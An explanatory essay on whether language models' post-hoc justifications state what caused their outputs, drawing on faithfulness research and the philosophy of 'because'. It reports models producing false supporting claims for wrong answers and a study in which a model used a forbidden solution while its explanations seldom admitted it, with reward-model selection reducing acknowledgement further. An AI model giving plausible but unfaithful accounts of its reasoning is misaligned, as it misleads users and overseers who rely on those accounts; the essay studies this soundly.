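# Whether language models' justifications of their outputs state the causes of those outputs

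## What happens when a model is asked why it gave an answer

Large language models, the computer systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, summarise documents and sort applications. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, it will usually produce a reason. A reason generated after the output it concerns is called a post-hoc justification. People rely on these justifications when they decide whether to trust an answer or contest a decision, or when they want to find out where a system went wrong. A good argument is enough for some of these purposes, but others require the justification to state what actually caused the output, and it is far from obvious that it does.

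In one example, a user asks a model whether 91 is a prime number (a number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself), and the model outputs "91 is not prime, because 7 × 13 = 91". The arithmetic is correct and proves that 91 is not prime. In a second, imaginary example, a bank has a model read loan files and recommend "Approve" or "Refuse". Among many other details, one file mentions a gap in the applicant's employment and the applicant's postcode, and the model outputs "Refuse, because of the employment gap". The gap may have tipped the output towards refusal, but so may the postcode, the two together, or something else in the file, and the model could output the same sentence in every case.

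### One token at a time

In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given some text, called the context, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. After "So long and thanks for", the network in their illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and "your" and "that" lower probabilities. To generate text, a program draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the network again on the longer text. If the program drew "all", the network then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

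To compute the probabilities from the context, the network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, which multiply and add using constants (the weights) fixed during training. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are chosen. Because the program draws tokens at random, the same input can produce different outputs, as *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) points out.

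The same process produces decisions. Jurafsky and Martin explain that one can classify a sentence as positive or negative in tone by giving the model the sentence followed by "the sentiment is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The loan recommendation works the same way. When the model reaches the recommendation, "Refuse" and "Approve" each have some probability, and one of them goes into the text.

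When asked why, the model continues generating text as before. "Refuse" is now part of the context, and the network computes probabilities for what follows, producing "because of the employment gap" one token at a time. No separate mechanism examines the calculation that favoured "Refuse" and reports on it. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that such explanations reflect genuine introspection, because the process that explains is the same one that predicted and has no extra information about itself. Their argument is based on how models generate text, and only experiments on what models can detect about themselves could confirm it.

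The words "because of the employment gap" did not cause the answer "Refuse", since the model produced them afterwards. They may still describe a cause of it, such as some part of the calculation that responded to the gap in the file. Likewise, the model printed the equation "7 × 13 = 91" too late for it to cause the answer "not prime". The network may have worked with the factors internally before it answered, or training may have left it with only an association between 91 and "not prime". The equation would be an equally good justification to print in either case.

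The answer can also influence the justification. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports a case very close to the 91 example. The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether 500 numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 were prime; all of them were. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is actually 9685). In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677. Across this and two other sets of questions, the models' first token was "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, and a wrong answer always came with a justification. When each model was asked about its own false supporting claims in isolation, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%.

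"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" hypothesises that training pushes a model to continue its context coherently, so once it has answered "No" when asked whether a number is prime, it has to supply some factorisation. The models tested were from 2023 and answered without any working. Prompting them to think step by step first reduced the error rate on the primes to 10% or less. The effect is not limited to wrong answers, though.

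 A true factorisation could reach the page by the same route.

### Justifying afterwards and reasoning beforehand

The step-by-step working that helped with the primes is a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that a model generates before its answer. The loop is the same as before, and only the order of the text differs. Because text can influence only what the model generates after it, the answer can depend on the chain of thought.

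*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) compared explaining after choosing an answer with explaining first, using the smaller networks of the time. The task was to label a pair of sentences according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In PredictAndExplain, a classifier chose the label, and another component then wrote an explanation beginning with that label. In ExplainThenPredict, one network wrote the explanation first, and a separate classifier chose the label from the explanation alone, without seeing the sentences. Explaining first lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. In the paper's hand count on 100 test pairs, it raised the share of correct explanations from 35% to 50%, and to 64% with a better network. Graders counted an explanation as correct if it was a good argument for the label, and had no way of marking whether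 it matched what the classifier had done.

Researchers still use these two orders, now called predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict, and Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, equate the second with chain of thought. But the classifier in the 2018 design, ExplainThenPredict, saw only the explanation, so the label had to come from it. A current model that writes a chain of thought still has the question in its context when it answers, and may get the answer directly from the question. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe can sometimes read the final answer from the network's internal activity before the chain of thought begins. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions that the model may not have settled on the answer a probe reads, since the probe may be picking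 up whichever candidate the model is about to write down. Reasoning written before an answer may therefore still be a justification produced after the model chose that answer, and the order of the text alone doesn't show whether it is.

Developers now train models to produce chains of thought by default, but models still give post-hoc justifications. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers that covers GPT-5.5, describes a multi-step conversation in which the system carries forward the inputs and outputs but discards the reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, users of the earlier models o3 and o4-mini see only a summary of the reasoning. So if a loan officer types "Why?" one turn after the model answers "Refuse", the model may generate its explanation from the file and that answer, without the original reasoning in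 its context.

### Where the form of a justification comes from

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token across billions of tokens of web text, which is full of people explaining things to one another. In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) hypothesised that models pick up human habits of explanation from this text. They examined 200 GPT-4 responses to instructions that seemed likely to benefit from an explanation. On average, their three raters found an explanation in 64% of the responses, and would have given one to a friend in about 63% of cases.

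The explanations resembled people's in other ways too. They were selective, naming a few factors out of many, just as "because of the employment gap" names one factor out of a long file. They also often contained illustrations. An illustration need not show how anyone reached the answer. Kunz and Kuhlmann give the example of a speaker who explains that 12 divided by 4 is 3 by describing a pizza in 12 pieces shared among four people. These findings fit the hypothesis but do not prove it, since the study covered one model and did not trace the explanations back to the training text.

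Even when people write explanations for training, they may write them after seeing the answer. Camburu and colleagues gave annotators two sentences and the correct label, and asked why the label was correct. One pair was "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", which contradict each other. An annotator explained that holding a stick takes hands. This explanation supports the label but doesn't record how anyone arrived at it, because the annotator already had the label.

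Later stages of training add examples of instructions with good responses, and then preferences. People, or another model, choose the better of two responses to a prompt, and training makes responses like the chosen one more probable. The chosen response can still be false. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a real dataset, the prompt asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, and the response chosen over "Yes" claims that Americans call all processed bottled foods "smoothies".

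A rater who sees only text cannot compare an explanation with the calculation behind the answer, and neither can a reward model, a network that stands in for the rater during training. To test the effect of this, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and instructed it not to use the solution. Accuracy was 18 percentage points higher than when the book contained an unrelated solution, so the model was evidently using the book, but its explanations acknowledged the book only 1.6 points more often. When a reward model then picked the best of 16 responses to each problem, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% and the rate of acknowledgement fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

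The design rewarded concealment, since the prompt forbade what an honest explanation would have had to admit. That limits how far the numbers apply to ordinary questions. The design is still a fair model of the bank, where a reviewer would mark down "Refuse, because of the postcode" but cannot see whether the postcode changed the output.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Such ratings favour plausibility, which is how convincing a justification seems to people. Faithfulness is how accurately a justification represents what produced the output. Plausibility varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation that convinces a layperson but contains a flaw that a doctor sees. Faithfulness does not depend on the reader, because it is a relation between the justification and the model's computation. This also makes it harder to establish, since nobody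 can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different things.

A justification can be faithful, meaning that it states what caused the output, even if it is a poor argument. Suppose a model outputs "91 is prime, because 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it". The answer is wrong, but the justification is faithful if the model did reach it by checking only those three divisors. A justification can also be sound but unfaithful, as the sentence-labelling task shows. Camburu and colleagues describe a network that saw only the second sentence of each pair and still chose the right label 67% of the time, because certain words were associated with particular labels. "Nobody" and "sleeping", for instance, appeared mostly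 in contradictions. A model that relied on the word "sleeping" could still output a correct explanation of why the two sentences cannot both be true.

Models' explanations can be faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations helped other models predict the behaviour of the models that gave them, correcting up to about a third of wrong predictions. To make explanations more faithful, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models on one-word explanations that a separate method had identified as likely to be faithful. They measured an improvement in faithfulness on all three of their tasks.

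### Correct, supported, produced

One can ask whether an output is correct, what reasons support it, and what caused it. Answering the first two questions doesn't answer the third. The number 91 is not prime, since 7 × 13 = 91, but this would be true even if the model had guessed. Whether the bank should refuse the loan depends on its rules and on the applicant's prospects of repaying, and a gap in employment may well count against those prospects. Someone could settle all of that and still not know whether the gap or the postcode caused the model's output.

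The word "because" can introduce either what supports a claim or what caused it, so it is easy to mistake one for the other. A user who checks the model's multiplication, finds it right and concludes that the model tests numbers by looking for factors will not expect it to claim, wrongly, that 13 × 745 = 9677. The same mistake can do more harm to the loan applicant. After reading "because of the employment gap", the applicant may spend a year in steady work and apply again from the same address, only to be refused again if the postcode caused the first refusal.

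## What the word "because" claims

Linguists distinguish three uses of "because", depending on what the speaker is explaining. The philosopher Jonathan Shaheen introduces two of them with a gift of moss:

- "He brought her moss for her terrarium because he likes her."
- "He likes her, because he brought her moss for her terrarium."

The explanandum is what a speaker wants to explain, and the explanans is what the speaker offers to explain it. In the first sentence, the explanandum is the gift and the explanans is his liking her. This is the content use, in which the "because" clause explains the fact stated. The sentence with the comma must work differently, since the gift can't explain his liking her if his liking her explains the gift. Instead, the gift explains how the speaker is in a position to state that he likes her. Linguists call this the epistemic use.

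In the act use, "because" explains something the speaker has just done. The linguist Eve Sweetser's example is "What are you doing tonight, because there's a good movie on", where the movie explains why the speaker is asking. The act can also be nonverbal, as when someone knocks softly on a door and then adds "Because I don't want to wake their baby".

A content "because" in a model's justification explains what the answer is about, such as the number 91. It gives the cause of the output only if the answer is about the output itself. The same wording can often be read as explaining either the subject matter or the output.

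### One meaning or several

Sweetser argued in 1990 that "because" is pragmatically ambiguous, meaning that the word has one meaning and listeners work out from the context whether the speaker is applying it to events, to a conclusion or to an act of speech. In a 2020 reply in the journal *Inquiry*, Shaheen agreed that the word has one meaning and that only what is being explained differs, but he held that grammar determines what is being explained.

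Shaheen compares "because" with "between" in "Johan kicked the ball between the cones". The phrase "between the cones" describes where the ball was before the kick if it goes with "the ball", or where the ball went if it goes with "kicked the ball". "Between" has the same meaning in both readings but attaches to a different part of the sentence. He proposes that a because-clause can likewise attach to the statement before it, to the act of making that statement, or to the speaker's ability to make it.

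His evidence is that the epistemic and act uses disappear when the sentence's structure changes. Without the comma, "He likes her because he brought her moss" can only mean that bringing the moss made him like her. The same is true of the cleft sentence "It was because he brought her moss that he likes her", which splits off one part for emphasis. Negation can also reject one explanation in favour of another, as in "Hilda didn't help Tony because he was hurt but because her mother asked her to." The epistemic use doesn't allow this, because the comma keeps the "not" from applying to the because-clause.

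The order of stacked because-clauses matters too. "You went to the casino because you're addicted to gambling, because I saw you" makes sense because the addiction explains the trip and the sighting explains how the speaker knows. In the reverse order, "You went to the casino, because I saw you because you're addicted to gambling", the addiction can only explain the sighting. Once a because-clause has attached to the speaker's assertion, a later one cannot explain the event being asserted.

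Shaheen concludes that the uses never occur in the same grammatical position, and that this is a reason to treat them as one. Linguists reason the same way about sounds. English speakers pronounce the "p" in "pin" with a puff of air and the "p" in "spin" without one, but both count as the same sound because neither occurs in the other's place. When a speaker states what is being explained, as in "I'm asking because there's a movie on", the act use becomes a content use.

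Shaheen's tests show that grammar restricts the possible readings, but not that it settles which one is meant. He grants that the moss sentence with the comma still has a content reading alongside the epistemic one, so the choice between them must depend on something else, and context is the obvious candidate. The linguist Paul Kroeger, in LibreTexts' *Introduction* to a textbook chapter on "because", keeps Sweetser's term and argues that the word has one sense that speakers use in different domains. He also finds that every use can follow a pause, but only the content use can occur without one. His account fits the evidence better than the view that context alone, or grammar alone, determines the reading.

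LibreTexts' *Structural issues*, a later part of the same chapter, gives two more tests. One is to move the because-clause to the front. "Because I saw Arnold driving a 1995 minivan, he sold his Jaguar" has only the bizarre reading that the sighting led Arnold to sell. The other is to reply "That is not true". If A claims that Mary is leaving her husband because he refuses to look for a job, B can answer "That is not true; Mary is leaving her husband because he drinks too much". But if A claims "Mary is at home, because her car is in the driveway", B can use "That is not true" only to deny that Mary is at home, not to object that A really knows this from having just talked to her.

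The second test is awkward for Shaheen. If an epistemic "because" asserted an explanation of how the speaker knows, a listener should be able to deny that explanation. One could reply that the speaker offers the explanation as a separate comment and that "That is not true" denies only the main statement. Either way, a user who doubts that a model got its answer from the evidence it cites may have to ask about that separately.

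### Facts that have no causes

The content use also covers explanations that don't involve causes. Nothing caused 91 not to be prime. In a 2017 paper, Shaheen argued that "because" has a second sense for such cases, which he connects with grounding, the relation between a fact and whatever makes it the case. He contrasts "Vixens visit here because rabbits visit here" with "Vixens visit here because female foxes visit here". The rabbits attract the vixens, so they are a cause. The female foxes' visits don't cause the vixens' visits, since a vixen is a female fox.

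His main evidence is a standard test for ambiguity, in which a single use of a word has to carry two senses. "Ball" can mean a round object or a dance, and "The ball is spherical and took place at noon" sounds like a joke. Combining the two vixen sentences into "Vixens visit here because rabbits and female foxes do" has a similar effect. Shaheen thinks the causal sense is basic and the grounding sense is a metaphorical extension of it.

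Some philosophers treat grounding as a kind of causation, so for them one sense of "because" is enough. *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* argues that tests of this kind may be much harder to carry out than people had thought. A combined sentence can sound odd for reasons other than ambiguity, for instance because one half of it is trivial. But whether the factorisation of 91 "grounds" or in some extended sense "causes" the fact that 91 is not prime, the relation is between facts about numbers and doesn't involve a model.

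### Reasons and plain causes

When a sentence describes an action, its because-clause may give the agent's reason. In *Some New Observations on ‘because (of)’*, Solstad compares "The dog was put down because of its aggressiveness" with "Last winter, a homeless person died because of low temperatures". The aggressiveness was somebody's reason for putting the dog down. The low temperatures were not a reason anyone acted on, and Solstad calls this reading a "plain cause". He holds that "because" expresses the same causal relation in both sentences, but that the thing caused differs. The cold caused a death, while the aggressiveness caused an intention in whoever decided to have the dog put down.

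A "because" sentence can involve an agent and still lack a reason reading. In "The dog had to be put down because of its aggressiveness", the words "had to" remove that reading, so the aggressiveness explains why it was necessary to put the dog down, whatever anyone's motives were.

Solstad also finds a difference between "because" and "because of". "Bill must have gone back home because the jacket is missing" can give either Bill's motive for going home or the speaker's evidence that he went. If the sentence ends with "because of the missing jacket" instead, it can only give Bill's motive. "Because of" followed by a noun therefore lacks the epistemic reading, though Solstad admits he has no final explanation for this. The listener also has to infer which fact about the noun is the cause. If people take the bus "because of the gas prices", the cause is presumably that the prices are high,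 not merely that gas has a price.

Solstad's view that "because" has a single sense covering both reasons and plain causes is open to dispute. "She left early because she wanted to catch the last train and is bad at judging time" combines a reason with a plain cause and sounds fine, which supports him. But suppose John's drinking problem causes him to go to the pub, and is Jane's reason for going there to check on him. "Jane and John are going to the pub because John has a drinking problem" sounds like a pun, as it would if "because" had two senses. Solstad's account also relies on a rule that whenever a fact causes someone's intention, that fact is the person's reason for it. He concedes that he lacks the theory of causation the account needs, and some cases seem to break the rule.

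### Giving a reason

*Reasons and 'because'* (Freitag, 2024) describes one such case. John is in London and wants Mary to come. He gets Julie to hide his presence from Mary and convince her that Joan is there instead, so Mary sets off to see Joan. An observer can truly say "Mary goes to London because John is there", since his being there started the chain of events. But his presence isn't Mary's reason for going, because she doesn't know about it. Solstad could reply that a reason must cause the intention more directly, but he would then have to explain what counts as direct.

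Freitag uses the case to distinguish two uses of "because". An explanatory use describes what produced an action, while a reason-giving use expresses the speaker's reason without doing so. Suppose John really is in London and Mary knows it. When she says "I go to London because John is there", Freitag thinks she is giving a reason. When she has just attended a lecture on neurophysiology and says "I go to London because my XYZ-neurons have fired", she is offering an explanation.

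He has two tests for telling them apart. Mary can put "probably" in front of the sentence about her neurons, but if she said "Probably I go to London because John is there", she would sound like a stranger speculating about her own behaviour. The second test is what happens when she finds out she was wrong. If the neurons did not fire, she still intends to go to London and looks for another explanation, but if John is not in London, she stays at home.

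According to Freitag, then, Mary makes no claim about what explains her trip. "I go to London" expresses an intention, "John is there" expresses a belief, and "because" expresses that the intention rests on the belief. This analysis covers only first-person statements in the present tense. Freitag counts "I intended to go to London because John was there" as an explanation, as he does a similar remark about someone else. He also draws a conclusion about the nature of motivating reasons (the considerations in the light of which people act), but the distinction between these uses of "because" doesn't depend on it.

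The "probably" test is weaker than it looks. "Probably I have a headache" is just as odd, but someone who says "I have a headache" is still making a claim, which is false if they are lying. The unpacking test is better, since it shows that Mary's reason supports her plan and isn't a theory about it, but it doesn't show that she makes no claim about why she is going. A friend who suspects another motive can say "That's not true, you're going because Joan is there", and this sounds like an ordinary contradiction. Freitag sets such exchanges aside by assuming that his speakers are sincere. That may be a reasonable simplification for Mary, but not for a model, because the question there is whether the reason it gives is the one that caused its output.

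### What the two justifications need in order to be true

"91 is not prime, because 7 × 13 = 91" passes the test of moving the clause to the front, since "Because 7 × 13 = 91, 91 is not prime" is equally acceptable and means the same. The sentence therefore has a content reading, on which it is true whatever happened inside the model. By contrast, "91 is not prime, because the textbook lists it as composite" stops making sense when the clause moves, since a textbook doesn't make a number composite.

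The comma also allows an epistemic reading, on which the equation explains how the model is in a position to state that 91 is not prime. This reading is about the model, but it still doesn't claim anything about what produced the answer. A student might remember from school that 91 is not prime, say so, and then work out 7 × 13 to be sure. The multiplication now puts her in a position to state it, even though her answer came from memory.

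"I said it is not prime because 7 × 13 = 91" is ambiguous in the same way as the sentence about Johan and the ball, even though it mentions the act of saying. If the because-clause belongs with "it is not prime", the sentence means only that the model gave a mathematical explanation. If it belongs with "said", the sentence means that the factorisation explains why the model produced the output.

Even that claim could be true but mislead the user. Suppose people worked out long ago that 7 × 13 = 91 and wrote in many places that 91 is not prime, and training on their text left the model with an association between "91" and "not prime". The output would then depend on the factorisation indirectly, as Mary's trip depended on John. The user probably wants to know whether the model worked with the factors when it answered. "I multiplied 7 by 13, and that is how I reached the answer" would mean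 that it did, and would be false if the model had only the association.

"Refuse, because of the employment gap" is harder to interpret. If Solstad is right about "because of", the sentence has no epistemic reading, in which the gap would merely be evidence for something else. Several other readings remain, partly because "Refuse" can be an instruction to the bank or the name of the option the model picked.

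Read as an instruction, the sentence resembles "Quiet, because of the baby", where the baby is a reason for the listener to be quiet. The justification then means that the bank should refuse the loan and that the gap is why it should. Like Solstad's "had to" sentence, it makes no claim about anyone's motives. For it to be true, the bank's rules or the applicant's prospects of repaying must make the gap count strongly enough against the loan. It could be true even if the model's calculation ignored the gap.

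If "Refuse" stands for "I recommend refusing", the because-clause may explain the recommendation. On this reading, the sentence is true only if the gap helped to cause the output, so it is false if the postcode alone caused it. On Solstad's account, this reading has two versions. If the clause gives a plain cause, the gap only has to have affected the output. If it gives the model's reason, the gap has to have caused an intention or something like one, so the model must be capable of having such states.

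Finally, the model may be giving a reason in Freitag's sense. It would then be expressing a belief about the file and a recommendation based on that belief, and asserting nothing about causes. The sentence could be insincere, but strictly it could not be a false report. This reading also requires the model to have beliefs, or states that function as beliefs, to express. It applies better to a recommendation the model is still making than to one it defends afterwards, because Freitag counts looking back on a past intention as explaining it, not as giving a reason for it.

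If a model recommends that a bank refuse an application "because of the employment gap", a reviewer could naturally object in two ways. A reviewer who replies "That's not true, our rules allow gaps of up to a year" is denying that the bank should refuse on account of the gap. One who replies "That's not true, it was the postcode" is denying that the gap caused the output. "The employment gap" is also ambiguous, whichever reading of "because" is meant. It could mean that there is a gap at all, that the gap is long, or that it is recent.

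### Which wordings commit the model

A justification makes a claim about what caused the output when the speaker offers it to explain the output rather than to express a reason. Small changes in wording can determine which of these the speaker is doing.

| Wording | What the because-clause explains | Claim about the output's cause? |
|---|---|---|
| "91 is not prime, because 7 × 13 = 91" | Why 91 is not prime, or how the model can assert it | No |
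| "I said it is not prime because 7 × 13 = 91" | Why 91 is not prime, or why the model said so | Only if the clause goes with "said" |
| "The loan had to be refused because of the employment gap" | Why refusal was necessary | No |
| "Refuse, because of the employment gap" | Why the bank should refuse, or why the model recommends it | Only if it explains the recommendation |
| "I recommend refusing because of the employment gap" | The recommendation | Yes, unless the model is only giving a reason |
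| "I recommended refusing because of the employment gap" | The past recommendation | Yes |
| "I probably recommended refusing because of the employment gap" | The past recommendation | Yes, as a guess |

The past tense rules out the reason-giving use of "because". If Freitag's test is sound, "probably" does too, so a hedged justification can be more clearly about the cause of the output than a confident one. The sentence "The loan had to be refused" doesn't describe the workings of the model that printed it, though a loan officer could easily take it for an account of how the model reached its recommendation.

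The user's question can also determine what the "because" explains. In Shaheen's account, an ordinary why-question calls for a content "because", and an epistemic or act "because" is a suitable answer only when the question repeats what someone has said in order to ask why they said it. "Why should we refuse this loan?" is about the loan, so the reply "Because of the employment gap" is true if the gap justifies refusing. "Why did you recommend refusing?" is about the output, so the same reply is false if the gap had no effect on the output. If a loan officer types only "Why?", the question could be either of these, and the reply "Because of the employment gap" doesn't show which one the model has answered.

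## How explaining differs from stating a cause

A loan officer who asks a language model "Why did you recommend refusing?" is asking about its output. The reply might state what caused the output, or it might explain the output. People rarely distinguish these in ordinary talk, but many philosophers do, and under their distinction a justification could explain an output without naming anything that caused it.

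### Events and facts

In a 1967 paper, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that causation is a relation between particular events, and people can describe the same event in many ways. He had earlier given the example of a hurricane that causes a catastrophe. If one newspaper reports the hurricane on page 5 and another reports the catastrophe on page 13, then the event reported on page 5 of the first newspaper caused the event reported on page 13 of the second. That statement is true, but it doesn't explain why the catastrophe happened.

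On this view, explanation relates facts. A fact is what a whole sentence states, such as that the wind was strong enough to tear off roofs. P. F. Strawson made the same distinction in a 1985 essay. He held that causation is a natural relation that holds between things in the world however they are described, while explanation is an intellectual relation that holds between facts or truths and depends on the description.

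A true statement that one event caused another stays true if the events are redescribed, but an explanation can become false. Suppose line 14, the longest line of the loan file, gives the applicant's months out of work and her postcode, and the network's processing of that line caused it to output "Refuse". "The processing of the line with the employment gap", "the processing of the line with the postcode" and "the processing of the longest line" all refer to the same event, so putting any of them in front of "caused the output" makes a true sentence. But "The model output 'Refuse' because the line mentioned an employment gap" and "The model output 'Refuse' because the line contained that postcode" cite different facts, and one can be true while the other is false. "The model output 'Refuse' because the line was the longest" is probably false, even though the processing of the longest line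 did cause the output.

A true statement of the cause may therefore be useless to the applicant, because it can identify the right event but leave her unsure whether to find steady work or move house. She needs to know which fact about the line mattered. In the philosopher Max Kistler's account of causal explanation, a fact about the cause is "causally responsible" for a fact about the effect. Davidson had to account for sentences claiming that a collapse was caused by the suddenness with which a bolt gave way, not merely by its giving way. He suggested that "caused" in such sentences means "causally explains".

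Davidson also had a formal argument against treating "caused" as a link between whole sentences. Suppose the phrase "caused it to be the case that" links "There was a short circuit" and "There was a fire". It seems one could replace either sentence with a logically equivalent one, or any name with another name for the same thing, and the whole would stay true. Let F be the class of all things if there was a fire, and the empty class if there wasn't. "There was a fire" is then equivalent to "F is the class of all things". Let N be the class defined the same way for "Nero fiddled". Since there was a fire and Nero did fiddle, F and N are the same class, so "N" can replace "F". But "N is the class of all things" is equivalent to "Nero fiddled". These replacements lead to the claim that the short circuit caused it to be the case that Nero fiddled, and the same steps would work for any other true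 sentence.

Davidson's argument depends on those two rules of replacement, and *A Puzzle About 'Because'* (Schnieder, 2010) gives a counterexample to the first rule for "because". "That snow is white is true" and "Snow is white" are true in the same circumstances. Most philosophers who work on truth accept "That snow is white is true because snow is white". Replacing the first part with its equivalent gives "Snow is white because snow is white", which is false, since nothing explains itself. Schnieder concludes that "because" connects the contents of sentences, and that sentences with even slightly different meanings have different contents. If "caused" worked the same way, Davidson's argument would fail and causation might relate facts, as some philosophers believe. Even then, naming the event that caused a refusal would not tell the applicant which fact about it mattered.

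Michael Levin denied that whether something explains an event depends on how it is described. He argued that statements of causal explanation, like statements of causation, allow one description of a thing to be replaced with another, and that certain because-sentences are shorthand for such statements. If Ms Jones is the bank's oldest customer, then on his view "because the bank's oldest customer had been out of work" should explain whatever "because Ms Jones had been out of work" explains. His critics replied that he had not shown the because-sentences to be shorthand for anything. They also objected that his argument runs into problems of scope, that is, whether a description is part of the explanation or only identifies whom the explanation is about. In their view, explaining is an act people perform with words, and which of two names they use for the same thing can affect whether it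 succeeds.

Levin may be right about names. Someone who knows who Ms Jones is can understand either sentence, and it seems too strict to call the one about the oldest customer false. But the employment gap and the postcode are not two names for the same thing, so his view doesn't justify swapping them.

### Explanations that cite no cause

If explanation is a relation between facts, none of those facts has to be a cause. One of Schnieder's examples is that Socrates' death made his wife, Xanthippe, a widow. A wife's becoming a widow just consists in her husband's dying, so no effect of the death had to reach Xanthippe. Schnieder uses the term "analytic" for explanations of what makes something the kind of thing it is. Another of his examples is that something is a water molecule because it consists of two hydrogen atoms bonded to one oxygen atom.

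The explanation "91 is not prime, because 7 × 13 = 91" fits this pattern, since having factors other than 1 and itself makes a number composite. Like other analytic explanations, it works in only one direction: the fact that 91 is not prime doesn't explain why 7 × 13 = 91. Schnieder finds the same asymmetry in Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro proposes that the pious is whatever the gods love, but he also admits that the gods love pious things because they are pious, so he can't hold that things are pious because the gods love them. A bank that treats its model as an oracle makes Euthyphro's mistake if it says both that the model recommends refusing a loan because the loan is a bad risk and that the loan is a bad risk because the model recommends refusing it.

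Nickel (2010), in *How General Do Theories of Explanation Have To Be?*, points out that causal theories of explanation don't cover mathematics or ethics. They also don't cover the loan justification when it explains why refusing would be right. Nickel argues that explanation has a common core across fields, since because-sentences obey some of the same constraints whatever they are about. One of these constraints is asymmetry. For example, astronomers accept that the moon appears in a certain place because of where it was earlier, but reject the claim that it appears there because of where it will be later.

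If Nickel is right, the mathematical "because" gives an explanation in the full sense, so an account can be "merely explanatory", meaning that it explains something without naming a cause. But this account explains a fact about 91, and the user may have wanted an explanation of the model's output.

### Information about a causal history

The output is an event, and David Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that explaining an event always means giving some information about its causal history. That history contains everything the event depended on, directly or through other events. A car crash may depend on an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Each has its own causes, and the history goes back at least to the birth of the driver's grandmother. Nobody could tell all of it, so every explanation gives only a part.

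An explanation does not have to name a cause. A speaker can say that the causal history included a certain kind of event, or describe the general character of the process. A speaker can also say what the history lacks. If someone asks why a CIA man was there when His Excellency dropped dead, a person who answers "coincidence" conveys that the history contains no plot. In the standard joke about empty explanations, a doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Lewis defends the doctor, who has at least ruled out that opium is inert and that merchants secretly slip a real drug to everyone who takes it.

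Lewis considers several apparent counterexamples, including a star that stops collapsing because the laws of physics allow no denser state, even though nothing pushed back against the collapse. He replies that this too is information about the causal history, namely that the stopping had no causes beyond those of the collapse itself. But if the absence of a cause counts as causal information, it is hard to see what could refute his thesis.

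Lewis does better with the case of Walt, who is immune to smallpox because he has antibodies. The antibodies don't cause Walt's immunity, since his immunity consists in having them. Lewis agrees that this explanation is non-causal. But he thinks it explains the fact that something protects Walt, which is not an event, and that we explain a fact of this kind by giving an instance, in this case the antibodies.

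"91 is not prime" states a fact of the same kind. It means that some whole number other than 1 and 91 divides 91, and the equation 7 × 13 = 91 gives an instance. Lewis could therefore accept that the equation explains why 91 is not prime without making an exception to his thesis about events. But on his view, the same equation explains the model's output only if it gives the user some information about what led to that output.

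How much someone learns from an answer depends on what they already know. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) assume that "because" communicates that one thing depends on another, typically causally, and that the listener works out the rest. In their example, Alice comes back from a work trip and Bob asks why she is so tanned. She says "I was just in Rome!", and he infers that it was sunny there and that she spent time outside. If he knows that it rained in Rome all week, her answer may leave him as puzzled as before. Similarly, a user who knows how language models learn might infer something from "7 × 13 = 91" that another user would not.

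### The flagpole and its shadow

People can easily mistake deriving an outcome for explaining it. The philosopher Carl Hempel proposed that, ideally, one explains an event by deducing that it happened from true premises, including at least one law of nature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* points out that his theory covers only the logical form of an explanation, not any physical connection between the event and the facts that explain it.

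The best-known objection to Hempel's account involves a flagpole. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow on level ground. One can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this explains why the shadow is that long. But one can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, the same angle and the same law. This second deduction meets all of Hempel's conditions, yet it doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall, because the pole's height was set by whoever made it.

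Lewis lists other deductions that fail to explain. Suppose a beer advertisement can appear on one television only through a broadcast that also reaches the neighbour's. From its appearance on the first screen, one can deduce that it appeared on the neighbour's, but neither appearance caused the other. A deduction can also use a premise that is irrelevant to the outcome. If nobody who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and a certain man takes them, it follows that he will not become pregnant. Harding and colleagues use this case to show that an explanation must do more than reduce surprise. Given certain background beliefs, hearing about the pills could make it less surprising that the man did not become pregnant, even though the pills did not prevent it.

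Suppose someone knows that a model always answers correctly when asked whether a number below 100 is prime. Because 7 × 13 = 91, they can deduce that 91 is not prime and that the model will therefore output "not prime". This deduction is valid whether the network multiplied 7 by 13 or only associated 91 with "not prime".

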